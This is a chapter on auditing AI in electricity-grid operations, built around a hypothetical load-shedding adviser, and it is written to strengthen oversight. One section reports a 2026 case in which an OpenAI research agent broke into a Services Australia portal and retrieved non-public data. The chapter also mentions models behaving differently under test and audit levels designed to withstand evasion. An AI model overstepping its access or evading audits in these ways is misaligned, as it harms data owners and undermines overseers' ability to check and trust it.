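None of the three jurisdictions prescribes a procedure for auditing how well infrastructure AI performs, but auditors can build a workable one from financial auditing, safety engineering and the newer practice of auditing AI developers. They find out what system the operator uses, agree on what it must achieve, collect records, run tests and write a conclusion that states its limits. Suppose the network company that uses the disconnection adviser commissions such an audit after two winters, during which the grid operator ordered the company to shed load 14 times.

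### Inventory and scope

The auditor begins by listing every AI system in the company, because managers may not know about all of them. Some AI comes inside other equipment, so CISA advises operators to ask for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, and to find out where any AI model runs. The auditor can check the company's inventory against those lists, the purchase records and the data connections that leave the control room.

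An audit can describe one part of a system accurately and still mislead its readers about the whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that develop the most capable AI models, calls such mistakes abstraction errors. An auditor may examine a company's most visible system and miss a riskier one elsewhere. The tested version may have different settings from the one in service, which the paper calls configuration drift. Components that are safe on their own may also be unsafe in combination. For example, even if the adviser's load estimates are good and the engineers are competent, a fluent explanation from the language model could persuade an engineer to accept a list without checking the one estimate that is wrong.

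The adviser's audit therefore covers more than the software. The auditor records the version of each component, the settings in force (including the weight given to repeated cuts) and every source of data. The audit also covers the screen, the shift engineers and the printed rota, because the company's case for safety relies on an engineer being able to reject the list and use the rota instead. The auditor leaves out cybersecurity, which other auditors already examine, and has to note this omission in the final report.

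### Criteria the system could fail

The auditor should fix the criteria before looking at any results, because afterwards it is tempting to choose whatever the system does well. Some criteria can come from general frameworks. Under the measurement part of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, an organisation shows that a system is valid and reliable and documents the conditions beyond which that may no longer hold, but the framework sets no pass mark. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), the paper that launched NIST's work on a profile for infrastructure, lists some stricter needs, including deterministic behaviour (the same input always gives the same output), graceful degradation (performance declines gradually and visibly when conditions worsen) and fail-safe operation. One of its examples is a plant-monitoring system that watches for changes outside its "verified regions of validity",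 the range of conditions in which it has been shown to work. An auditor can ask the company to define that range for the adviser.

An auditor using ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, checks different things, such as who is responsible for the adviser, whether the company has assessed the adviser's effects on people, and who approves changes.

The most useful criteria are usually the operator's own safety claims, once the auditor has made them precise enough to be false. A statement that the adviser "supports fair and reliable load shedding" is too vague to test. The company and the auditor might replace it with five claims:

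1. In at least 99 of 100 orders, the listed circuits carry the load that the grid operator wants removed.
2. The list never includes a circuit that serves a designated hospital or pumping station.
3. The list appears within 60 seconds.
4. The harm score reflects how many residents on each circuit depend on medical equipment.
5. An engineer can reject the list and shed the load from the printed rota within ten minutes.

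Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to define their own measures as well as validate the ones a company has selected. For the fourth claim, for example, a company choosing the measure itself would probably have offered to show that the harm score matches its register of medical equipment. The score does match the register perfectly, but the register is wrong.

### Logs, change records, overrides and near misses

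*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from explainability. A system is auditable if outsiders can obtain the documentation, data and logs they need to assess it, even if nobody can follow its internal reasoning. Good records can therefore partly make up for an opaque model. The paper reports that poor documentation and missing logs are a significant obstacle in practice, because AI developers often regard record-keeping as slow and optional.

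For each of the 14 orders, the auditor tries to reconstruct what data the adviser received, which version and settings it was running, what list and explanation it produced, what the engineer did and when, and how much load came off the network. The load figure should come from substation meters, which work independently of the adviser. If the log contains only the adviser's own estimate, the auditor cannot use the log to check that estimate.

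Change records show who altered the system and whether anyone tested it afterwards. If the supplier replaced the language model in January, December's explanations came from a different system, so auditors can learn little from them about the current one.

Staff overrides are harder to interpret. If the engineers accepted all 14 lists, the adviser may have been right every time, or the engineers may not have been checking. Timestamps help distinguish these explanations, since an engineer who approves a list of thirty circuits after eight seconds has not examined it. The reasons for each decision matter too. In Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026), participants who discussed AI for large investment decisions wanted an auditable record of how staff had used each output, and thought companies should not rely on a recommendation that nobody can explain or challenge. That standard is reasonable for a decision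 that takes months. In a ten-minute emergency, an engineer can record a reason with one keystroke at best, so the company has to design the list of reasons to choose from in advance.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a night when a circuit removed too little load but the engineer made up the difference in time. Companies easily lose track of near misses because there was no damage to report. The auditor can look for them in shift handover notes and interviews with engineers, then use them as test cases.

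None of these records would expose the flaw in the register, because residents who never registered do not appear in the company's data. The auditor needs data from outside the company. For a sample of circuits, the health service might supply the number of home ventilators and oxygen machines in each postcode, without names, and the auditor could compare those totals with the register. The comparison would clearly show the gap on the circuit where only five of forty residents had registered.

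### Replaying past events

In a replay, the auditor feeds data from a past moment into a separate copy of the system, so that nothing reaches the live network, and compares its output with later records. A replay does not need a real order, so the auditor is not limited to the small sample of fourteen. The auditor can pick any half hour with records, suppose that the grid operator asked for 50 megawatts, and add up the metered load on the circuits the adviser chose.

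For the result to be meaningful, the copy must match the live version and receive the data as they stood at the time, including errors that someone corrected later, because the adviser will not have corrected data in an emergency. The auditor should also leave out events that the supplier used to train or tune the model, since success on those may largely reflect memorization. Engineers usually build some randomness into language models, as CISA notes, so the auditor runs each replay of these models several times to see whether the explanation changes. Those repetitions test consistency and do not count as additional events.

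Replays work well for the first three claims, which have answers that the auditor can look up, but they do not work for the harm score without the outside data on medical equipment. This difficulty is general in AI assessment. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is notoriously hard to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend.

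### How much a clean result supports

Suppose the auditor runs 300 replays and the listed circuits carry enough load every time. The result looks perfect, but it supports a fairly modest conclusion. If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, the auditor sets this probability at 5 percent:

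(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an adviser makes no errors in *n* independent trials, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. For 300 replays, the limit is 1 percent. The auditor cannot claim a lower limit because an adviser that failed once in every 100 orders would still get through 300 replays without an error about one time in twenty. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 replays without an error. One error in 300 replays raises the limit from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

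Whether a 1 percent error rate is good enough depends on how often the system acts. The adviser receives about seven orders a winter, so it would produce one inadequate list roughly every 14 years. At the same rate, an anomaly detector that checks the grid every minute would make more than 5,000 errors a year.

The 3/*n* rule assumes that trials are independent. Three years of half-hourly records contain 52,560 possible starting points, which is enough for 30,000 replays, but many of those replays would not be independent. Replays from 5 p.m. and 5.30 p.m. on the same January evening, for example, share the same weather, much the same demand and the same faulty meter. If the adviser handles one correctly, it will almost certainly handle the other, so the second replay adds very little evidence.

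Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If the replays come in groups of *m* similar events, and *ρ* measures how strongly results within a group go together (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), the effective number of independent trials is

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

Suppose the 300 replays come from ten cold spells, with 30 from each. If *ρ* is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 19 independent trials and show only that the error rate is under about 15 percent. If *ρ* is 1, they are equivalent to ten trials, and the limit rises to about 26 percent. (The 3/*n* shortcut gives a slightly higher limit than it should at such small numbers.) A clean run contains no errors from which to estimate *ρ*, so the auditor must estimate it from something that does vary, such as the size of the adviser's error in predicting load. More replays from the same ten cold spells hardly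 help, and the auditor learns far more from replays of other winters, other kinds of weather and other states of the network.

### Parallel running and simulation

In parallel running, the system receives live data and produces recommendations that nobody in the control room sees, while staff work as usual. The auditor later compares the recommendations with what staff did. CISA encourages a network design that suits parallel running well, in which the control network pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no standing connection back in. Parallel running exposes practical faults that replays tend to miss, such as a late data feed, a meter that changes its format after an update, or a list that takes four minutes to appear when the computers are busy.

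Parallel running is most useful before a system goes live, or when a new version can run beside the old one. Verma and colleagues warn that an audit after launch may come too late to stop some harmful effects from spreading. But load-shedding orders are so rare that three months of parallel running might not include one, and the auditor would again have to use mock orders. The method also can't show how engineers would respond to the system's advice, because they never see it.

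Simulation covers conditions that the records lack. The auditor connects the adviser to a computer model of the network and might simulate a storm in which the mobile network fails and a third of the smart meters stop reporting, or two orders that arrive within an hour. Another scenario might be a sunny April afternoon with as much rooftop solar as the company expects in two years. The auditor checks the list and whether the adviser warns the engineer that it has lost data. Sheh and Stanley give the example of optimisation systems that degrade gracefully and alert human supervisors. An adviser would fail this test if it filled the gaps with last week's readings and presented its list without indicating any added uncertainty.

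The auditor chooses these scenarios to provoke failures, so the results do not yield an error rate, and successes do not count towards *n*. A simulator also contains its builder's assumptions. If the adviser and the supplier's simulator use the same outdated map of circuits, both will give the same wrong answer, so the auditor should first check that the simulator can reproduce several real events. Cascading failures, where Sharma and Pursiainen expect AI to perform worst, are probably the hardest to simulate faithfully. Models may behave differently when they can detect that they are being tested, so test inputs should resemble live ones as closely as possible.

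### Whether staff reject bad advice

The engineer's approval protects residents only if the engineer sometimes withholds it. The auditor can measure this on a training copy of the control-room screen that is not connected to any switch. Suppose 12 engineers each handle 20 simulated orders, spread over their normal training sessions and with the real ten-minute limit. The auditor plants an error in four of each engineer's 20 lists. The engineers know that some lists may be wrong, but not which. Together they see 48 flawed lists and 192 sound ones.

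Some errors should be easier to see than others. Half of the flawed lists might include a circuit that the screen marks as serving a hospital. The other half might overstate the load on one circuit, which an engineer can discover only by opening the substation reading. If the engineers reject 22 of the 24 lists with a hospital but only 7 of the 24 with an overstated load, they are catching conspicuous errors but missing most of the others. The auditor must also count rejections of sound lists, since an engineer who rejected every list would catch every error but make the adviser pointless. A rejection is useful only if the engineer then sheds the right amount of load in time by some other means.

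Low scores do not necessarily mean that the staff are careless. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as voltage readings, and to know what to do when the output is invalid. Showing the substation reading next to the adviser's estimate might help more in this case. The auditor should not plant errors about unregistered residents, because nothing on the screen would reveal those errors.

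People pay more attention when they know someone is assessing them, so the test probably overstates how well they perform at three in the morning. Auditors can check this against the live log. If engineers spend four minutes on a list in training and eight seconds in real emergencies, the training results are a poor guide to how they perform in emergencies. The company should also receive results for the group, not for named individuals, or engineers may protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful.

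### A drill in manual operation

To test the fifth claim, the auditor runs an exercise, announcing an order to shed load and declaring the adviser unavailable. An ordinary night shift, rather than a team of the most experienced engineers, works from the printed rota and sends its switching instructions to a dummy console. The auditor times the exercise from the order to the last instruction and calculates whether the instructions would have removed enough load. The rota also needs checking against the current network, because a circuit that served only houses three years ago may now serve a clinic.

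A ten-minute drill does not show that the company could manage for several days, as it might have to if a cyberattack disabled the supplier. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The figure appears in the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report that argues for making resilience a central aim of American AI security policy. The survey concerns manual operation in general, not the loss of an AI system, and it records respondents' beliefs about their organisations, which a drill might not confirm. A fuller exercise for the adviser would switch the training copy off for a weekend and put each shift through several orders.

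### Access to outputs, logs and the model

How much an auditor can learn depends on how much access the operator and supplier give. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs to a system and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some of its internal workings, and white-box access adds all of them. For example, an auditor who sees only outputs can estimate the weight on repeated cuts by giving the test copy pairs of circuits that are identical except that one lost power earlier that week. The auditor then raises the other circuit's harm score until the adviser's choice changes. With more access, the auditor can see from the change records that the weight has stayed at the supplier's default since installation, and can read the exact number in the configuration file. The supplier's design notes may explain why the engineers chose it.

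An auditor learns more by comparing the on-screen explanation with the calculation it is meant to describe than from full access to the language model, whose internal reasoning is hard to trace. For example, the auditor can check whether a circuit is ever described as free of medical equipment when the register lists five residents there who use it. However, outputs cannot prove that the test copy is the system in service. To check this, Brundage and colleagues propose statistical signatures, which are patterns in a model's behaviour that an auditor can match between the audited and deployed versions.

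Suppliers may worry that auditors will leak trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues point to safeguards that other industries use, such as work on the supplier's premises, monitored laptops and the "clean rooms" in which advisers examine confidential data before a merger. They add that the supplier should not be able to watch the tests, since it could then tune its system to pass them.

The operator often cannot grant this access alone. If the supplier runs the adviser on its own servers, it may hold the logs and the version history. CISA advises operators to define audit capabilities in their cloud contracts. A good clause for the adviser would entitle the auditor to a test copy, complete logs, the change history and notice of updates. It would also require the supplier to obtain comparable rights from the developer of its language model. The clause has to be in the original contract, because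 the supplier has little reason to agree to it after installation. Small utilities may need to negotiate jointly to get one.

When a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as is established practice in financial auditing. In infrastructure, this could penalise an operator for its supplier's refusal. That seems acceptable if the operator signed a contract without audit rights, and it would give other operators a reason to insist on them.

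### What an audit of the developer adds

The adviser's supplier probably licenses its language model from a large AI developer, and another auditor may already have examined that developer. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires such audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers.

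The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires certain developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. It covers developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer can require review on its premises and restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's safety requirements, describe and explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and set out the audit's methods and the information reviewed.

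Developers must publish each model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, and the annual audit covers that duty. The adviser's auditor can read those statements to see whether they cover control-room work. The annual audit report should also show the auditor whether the developer follows its own procedures for assessing new models and responding to serious incidents.

An audit under the Illinois Act will not show whether the model explains a load-shedding list correctly. The Act focuses on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model materially contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades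 control. If a misleading explanation led an engineer to cut power to forty residents with medical equipment, the incident would fall below the casualty threshold, and it would not be one of the listed kinds however many people it harmed.

How thoroughly a developer is audited matters as well as what the audit covers. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to accept without checking. Their cost figures are rough estimates.

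| Level | Duration and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | Weeks to a few months; model outputs and some internal documents | No evidence, in three weeks of tests, that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| **AAL-2, moderate** | Months; some model internals, samples of logs, incident records, staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
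| **AAL-3, high** | Several years; full access to models and decisions, with continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, hardware checks | The company complies even on the assumption that it tries to evade the checks | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

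In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable, expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, and regarded the two highest levels as not yet feasible. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of frontier models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The Illinois Act does not use these levels, so two audits that both satisfy it could differ a good deal in depth.

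When the adviser's auditor receives a developer's report, the level indicates how far the auditor can rely on it. The auditor also has to check which model the report covers. A developer may commission an audit of its flagship model while the supplier uses a smaller one or a version with its own instructions and filters. Even a thorough audit of the flagship would then provide little evidence about the model in the control room.

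The same scale roughly fits the operator's own audit, although the prices would differ because auditing a single adviser is a much smaller job than auditing a frontier developer. At the first level, the auditor would spend a few weeks with a test copy and accept the company's word that it matched the live system. At the second, the auditor would verify the match, read the logs, interview engineers from several shifts and repeat some of the company's tests. The second is the lowest level that makes sense for a system whose errors can cut power to a home ventilator, because a test copy does not reveal the adviser's most serious weaknesses, which lie in the register and in how staff use its advice.

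### The written conclusion

The auditor lets the company correct factual errors in a draft report, but not change the auditor's judgements. How much of the final report to publish is a separate decision. Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard structure that covers the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The report should also list validity conditions, which are the assumptions that must remain true for readers to rely on the conclusions. If one of these assumptions fails, the conclusions should lapse automatically.

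If the tests turned out as in the examples above, and the night shift completed its drill in 17 minutes, the conclusion on the disconnection adviser might read:

> The auditor examined version 4.2 of the adviser, with the settings in force on 1 October, and confirmed that the test copy matched the live system. The auditor did not examine cybersecurity or the internal workings of the language model. In 300 replays from ten cold spells, the listed circuits always carried the required load. Many of these replays resemble one another, so they do not establish the company's claim of fewer than 1 failure in 100 orders. In simulations of a sunny spring afternoon, the adviser overestimated the load on several circuits. The harm score does not reflect the number of residents who depend on medical equipment, because registration varies widely between neighbourhoods. Engineers rejected most lists that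 contained an obvious error but only 7 of 24 that overstated the load. The night shift took 17 minutes to shed load from the printed rota, and the limit is ten. These conclusions lapse if the supplier changes the model or its settings, if the company changes the control-room screen, or if rooftop solar capacity grows by more than a tenth.

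## How often to audit, and what to watch between audits

The sample conclusion on the disconnection adviser lapses when the supplier changes the model or its settings. If a new version arrives three weeks after an annual audit, the company relies for the other 49 weeks on software that no independent person has examined. A fixed audit schedule works tolerably for an electrical transformer, which changes little in a year apart from wear, but it works badly for software because the supplier can change it at any time between audits.

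### How long an audit stays valid

Suppose that material changes, meaning changes that undo the audit's conclusions, arrive at random at an average rate of *r* a year, and that audits take place every *T* years. The probability that no change has arrived by time *t* after an audit is e^(−*rt*). The average of this probability over the whole interval is the share of time that the operator spends on an audited version:

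(1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*)

With four changes a year and annual audits, *rT* is 4 and the share is about 0.25, so the system runs unaudited about 75 percent of the time. Quarterly audits reduce that to about 37 percent.

| Time between audits | Unaudited, 1 change a year | Unaudited, 4 changes a year | Unaudited, 12 changes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 4% | 15% | 37% |
| Three months | 12% | 37% | 68% |
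| One year | 37% | 75% | 92% |
| Two years | 57% | 88% | 96% |
| Three years | 68% | 92% | 97% |

To get the unaudited share below 10 percent at four changes a year, the auditor would have to come about every 20 days.

The formula assumes that changes arrive independently and at a steady average rate, that a single material change voids the whole audit, and that an audit takes no time. Voiding the whole audit is too strict, since a new language model does not change how long a night shift needs to work through the printed rota. The assumption of independent arrival also often fails, because many suppliers release updates on a schedule. If a supplier releases a version every three months, quarterly audits cover nearly all of the year when the auditor comes the day after each release, but only four days when the auditor comes the day before.

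Real audits also take months. ReliabilityFirst is one of the six regional organisations that audit American grid companies for NERC. Its *CMEP Engagement Timelines* (2025) allows about 30 days for reviewing the evidence and another 60 for the final report. At four changes a year, there is a 63 percent chance that a new version arrives within those 90 days, before the final report on the old one is ready.

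### Audit intervals in current law

NERC's rules have long required an audit at least every three years for the organisations that balance the grid or operate transmission. Other companies have no single interval. Under NERC's *Risk-Based Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program (CMEP)*, each regional organisation adjusts the frequency and depth of its checks to the risk a company poses to the grid. Between audits, it can ask a company for a self-certification. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional organisations, responds to these within 45 days. NERC (2026) has also proposed registering "computational loads", a category aimed at large data centres. The proposal would change the rules on who must register but would not change audit intervals.

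Companies receive at least 270 days' notice of an audit, according to *Compliance Audits* from MRO, the regional organisation for the Midwest, and learn 120 days ahead which period and requirements it will cover. This is reasonable for an audit that looks back over years of records. But an AI supplier making four changes a year would release about three new versions during the notice period, and an operator could postpone any awkward ones until after the audit.

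Singapore requires more frequent audits. According to its Cyber Security Agency (CSA), owners of critical information infrastructure must have their compliance audited at least every two years by an auditor whom the Commissioner of Cybersecurity approves or appoints. The Commissioner can order more frequent audits in a particular case. The amended Act, which LawPlayer reproduces unofficially, also requires a risk assessment at least once a year. If another company owns the infrastructure, a parallel section of the Act requires the provider of the essential service to obtain the owner's commitment to the same two-yearly audit. A similar rule for AI would help an operator whose supplier runs the adviser on its own servers, because the audit right would no longer depend on the operator's bargaining power.

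Germany, by contrast, has made reporting less frequent. Operators of critical infrastructure used to send evidence of their cybersecurity to the federal security office, the BSI, every two years. According to LocateRisk's *KRITIS Reporting Requirements Under Section 39 of the BSIG*, the new law extends this to three years, and in exchange the BSI tracks more closely whether operators fix the weaknesses they have found. This source is a vendor's AI-generated summary, so it is a weak authority for the details. The trade may be sensible for cybersecurity, where known weaknesses often go unfixed for years, but it does little for software that changes substantially before the next evidence is due.

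An AI audit on the same two- or three-year cycle would leave the adviser unaudited for roughly nine-tenths of the time.

### Audits triggered by events

The alternative is to audit when something happens that could make the last audit's conclusions untrue. The scope depends on the event. After the supplier installs a new version, the auditor can repeat the replays and the checks on the explanations, and leave the manual drill for the annual visit. A new use needs more work. If the company starts using the adviser to plan eight-hour maintenance cuts in summer, nobody will have tested the harm score for long daytime outages, and the old criteria may not cover them.

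An incident calls for an investigation of what went wrong and why the last audit missed it. A change at the supplier can also matter, even when the software stays the same. If another company buys the supplier, or the supplier moves to a different language-model developer, the auditor needs to check that the logs, the test copy and the contractual right of access are still available.

This arrangement depends on somebody declaring that a change is material. The EU's AI Act leaves the initial judgement to the supplier, who knows about the change first but has the strongest reason to call it minor. Under Singapore's Act, the owner must tell the Commissioner within 30 days of any material change to the design, configuration, security or operation of the infrastructure, and the Commissioner can then order an extra audit. But the owner still decides which changes to report.

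For the adviser, the auditor could write the triggers into the audit report, where the validity conditions already cover some of them. The company would record every change, including those it considers trivial, and explain each decision not to call the auditor. The auditor would later check a sample of those explanations, and the regulator would settle disagreements.

A numerical trigger leaves less to argue about. The company could run the old and new versions on the same 300 replays and treat the change as material if they choose different circuits in more than three of them. The old evidence no longer applies to the new lists, even though they may well be better. The company should always compare the new version with the one the auditor examined. If it compares each version only with the one before, ten small changes can add up to a large one without setting off the trigger. Changes to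 the language model need a separate test because they alter the explanation but not the choice of circuits.

Urgent security fixes are an exception to any rule that requires testing a new version before installing it. Operators have to install these fixes at once and test afterwards, within a fixed number of days. Otherwise the rule would give them a reason to keep running software with known security holes.

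### Measuring data drift

The adviser can become unreliable while its software stays exactly the same, because the network around it changes. Data drift means that the data entering a system no longer resemble the data on which people tested it. One common measure, the population stability index (PSI), comes from credit scoring. The analyst divides a quantity into bands and compares the share of readings in each band at the time of the audit, *pᵢ*, with the share now, *qᵢ*:

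PSI = Σ (*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*) ln(*qᵢ*/*pᵢ*)

The index is zero if no band's share has changed, and any rise or fall in a band's share adds to it. Suppose many homes on one circuit have installed rooftop solar since the audit. The table compares the circuit's load on spring afternoons at the time of the audit and now.

| Load on the circuit | Share at the audit | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
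| Below 4 megawatts | 20% | 45% | 0.203 |
| 4 to 8 megawatts | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Above 8 megawatts | 30% | 15% | 0.104 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **100%** | **0.329** |

Analysts treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large shift, so this circuit needs attention. These thresholds are rules of thumb, and the PSI depends on where the analyst draws the bands and how many readings there are. The analyst must also compare readings from the same season, or normal winter changes will look like drift.

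A high PSI shows that the inputs have changed, not that the adviser is wrong. The adviser can also be wrong when the PSI is low. For example, the register of medical equipment was incomplete on the day of the audit and is just as incomplete now, so its PSI would be close to zero. The company therefore also needs to measure errors directly. This is easy for the load estimates, because the adviser can predict the load on every circuit each half hour, whether or not there is an order, and the company can compare the predictions with the substation meters. No meter can check the harm score, so the company would have to ask the health service for new totals at regular intervals.

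Ofgem lists monitoring and periodic review as separate stages in an AI system's life, and a review can end in a decision to retire the system. Ofgem also wants assurance to cover how the wider system behaves in real conditions. For the adviser, that wider system includes the engineers.

### Overrides, near misses and who gets the alarm

The override rate, the share of recommendations that staff change or reject, is most useful for a system that makes many recommendations. Suppose engineers dismissed 30 percent of an anomaly detector's alerts at the time of the audit and now dismiss 5 percent. The company should investigate a sharp fall like this, just as it would a sharp rise. It can use decision times and planted errors to find out whether the engineers are still checking the alerts. With only seven orders a winter, the adviser's live override rate is almost uninformative, so the company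 has to rely on regular practice orders.

Near-miss counts need similar care. A rise from two to nine in a year could mean that the adviser is getting worse or that engineers have become more willing to report. A regulator that penalises the higher number will probably receive fewer reports the following year. It is better to ask what the near misses had in common and whether the company did anything about them.

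An alarm is only useful if it reaches someone who can act on it and someone who has no reason to ignore it. If a third of the meters stop reporting, the shift engineer must know at once. A drift alarm can wait until morning, but it should go to internal audit at the same time as the manager responsible for the adviser, because that manager may have chosen the product. The outside auditor should receive any alarm that signals a breach of a validity condition, and the operator should need the auditor's agreement to raise the alarm threshold.

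Too many alarms defeat the purpose of monitoring. If the company tests 400 circuits every month and each test has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, staff will investigate about four healthy circuits a month, which is manageable. Testing daily with the same threshold would produce about 120 false alarms a month, and staff would soon stop opening the messages.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

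Some events are too serious to wait for the next audit. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, Article 73 of the AI Act will require the supplier of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. The supplier must report a "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure immediately, and at most two days after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and fifteen for most other serious incidents. The first report can be incomplete. An operator that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the supplier and then the authority.

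The word "irreversible" will probably keep many power cuts out of the two-day category. If the adviser disconnects the wrong neighbourhood for six hours and the company then restores power, the disruption was serious but not irreversible. If a resident on a ventilator dies, the ten-day limit applies. The definition requires actual harm, so it excludes near misses, and the duty applies only if the adviser is classed as high-risk.

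The NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity sets shorter reporting deadlines. Operators must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. But the directive addresses compromised networks and data, so an operator could reasonably doubt whether it covers a bad recommendation from software that nobody has attacked.

### The Medicare portal breach

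All of these deadlines start when a company becomes aware of the incident. A 2026 case in Australia shows how much time can pass before that. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without a public model's usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. There it retrieved public and non-public data.

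OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, through an inbox for public tip-offs. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily check and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email.

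The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, said officials were furious about the delay.

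The hole was still there on 15 September, so anyone else could have used it in the 88 days after the agent did. Because of the delay, an auditor who visited Services Australia in July would not have known of any incident to investigate, and a regulator would have had no reason to order an extra audit or warn other agencies with similar portals.

A strict reporting deadline would have solved only part of this problem. With a two-day limit starting on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to give notice by 14 August, 27 days earlier than it did but still eight weeks after the breach. Most of the delay came from OpenAI not noticing the breach. A deadline that starts when a company learns of a breach can even give it a reason not to look, so the deadline needs to come with a duty to monitor and to review logs within a set time.

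The government's failures in handling the disclosure were easier to fix. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found the timeliness and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had designed its incident procedures for malicious attacks, and that uncertainty over how novel this incident was kept officials from considering its wider implications early. PM&C recommended that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour. An infrastructure regulator needs the equivalent of a staffed duty desk, with a published address and a rule about whom to contact out of hours.

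Australia plans a law that would require AI companies to report security breaches and accept independent checks of frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). A new regulator could penalise companies that do not notify the government "rapidly", and the law will have to specify how many hours that means. The announced duties fall on AI companies. The case involved a developer's agent attacking a public service from outside, so it offers only indirect evidence about operators, whose own AI might fail without any intrusion for a security team to find.

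### Quarterly retesting and the price of frequent audits

One commercial scheme already combines full audits with more frequent tests. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up. It combines a SOC 2 examination, in which accountants report on a service company's controls, with certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. The agents also undergo technical tests every quarter. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such audits, and so has a commercial interest in the idea. In Schellman's arrangement with AIUC, AIUC provides the technical evaluations and Schellman the audit, and certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents.

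The division of labour is sensible, because a company's controls usually change more slowly than its model's behaviour. But unless the quarterly tests are timed to follow releases, the current version of a system that changes four times a year will be untested about 37 percent of the time. The scheme also covers the agent only as a product, so a certificate for the adviser would not show whether this company's engineers reject bad lists or can still use the printed rota.

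If, to use invented but plausible prices, a full audit of the adviser costs $200,000 and a retest after a new version costs $25,000, annual audits alone cost $200,000 a year, quarterly audits $800,000 and monthly audits $2.4 million. At four changes a year, moving from annual to quarterly audits adds 38 percentage points of coverage for another $600,000 a year, and moving from quarterly to monthly adds 22 more for another $1.6 million. One full audit and a retest after each of the four changes cost $300,000 a year. If the company keeps the old version in service until each retest is finished, it almost never runs an untested version, apart from urgent fixes.

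Spread across 800,000 homes, $300,000 a year is about 38 cents per home, which is little for a system that can cut off a home ventilator. Such a company will probably run short of qualified auditors and control-room staff time before it runs short of money. It can make better use of that limited time by doing the full audit in October and then freezing all but urgent changes until spring. Load-shedding orders come in winter, so this protects residents better than the same audit in April.

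For a utility with 8,000 homes, the same programme would cost $37.50 a home, which a regulator could hardly justify for a tool that only forecasts demand. But small utilities often buy the same product, so an auditor could test each new version once for all of them. Each utility would then pay separately only for checks on its own data, settings, staff and manual fallback.

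## How auditors are appointed, paid and checked

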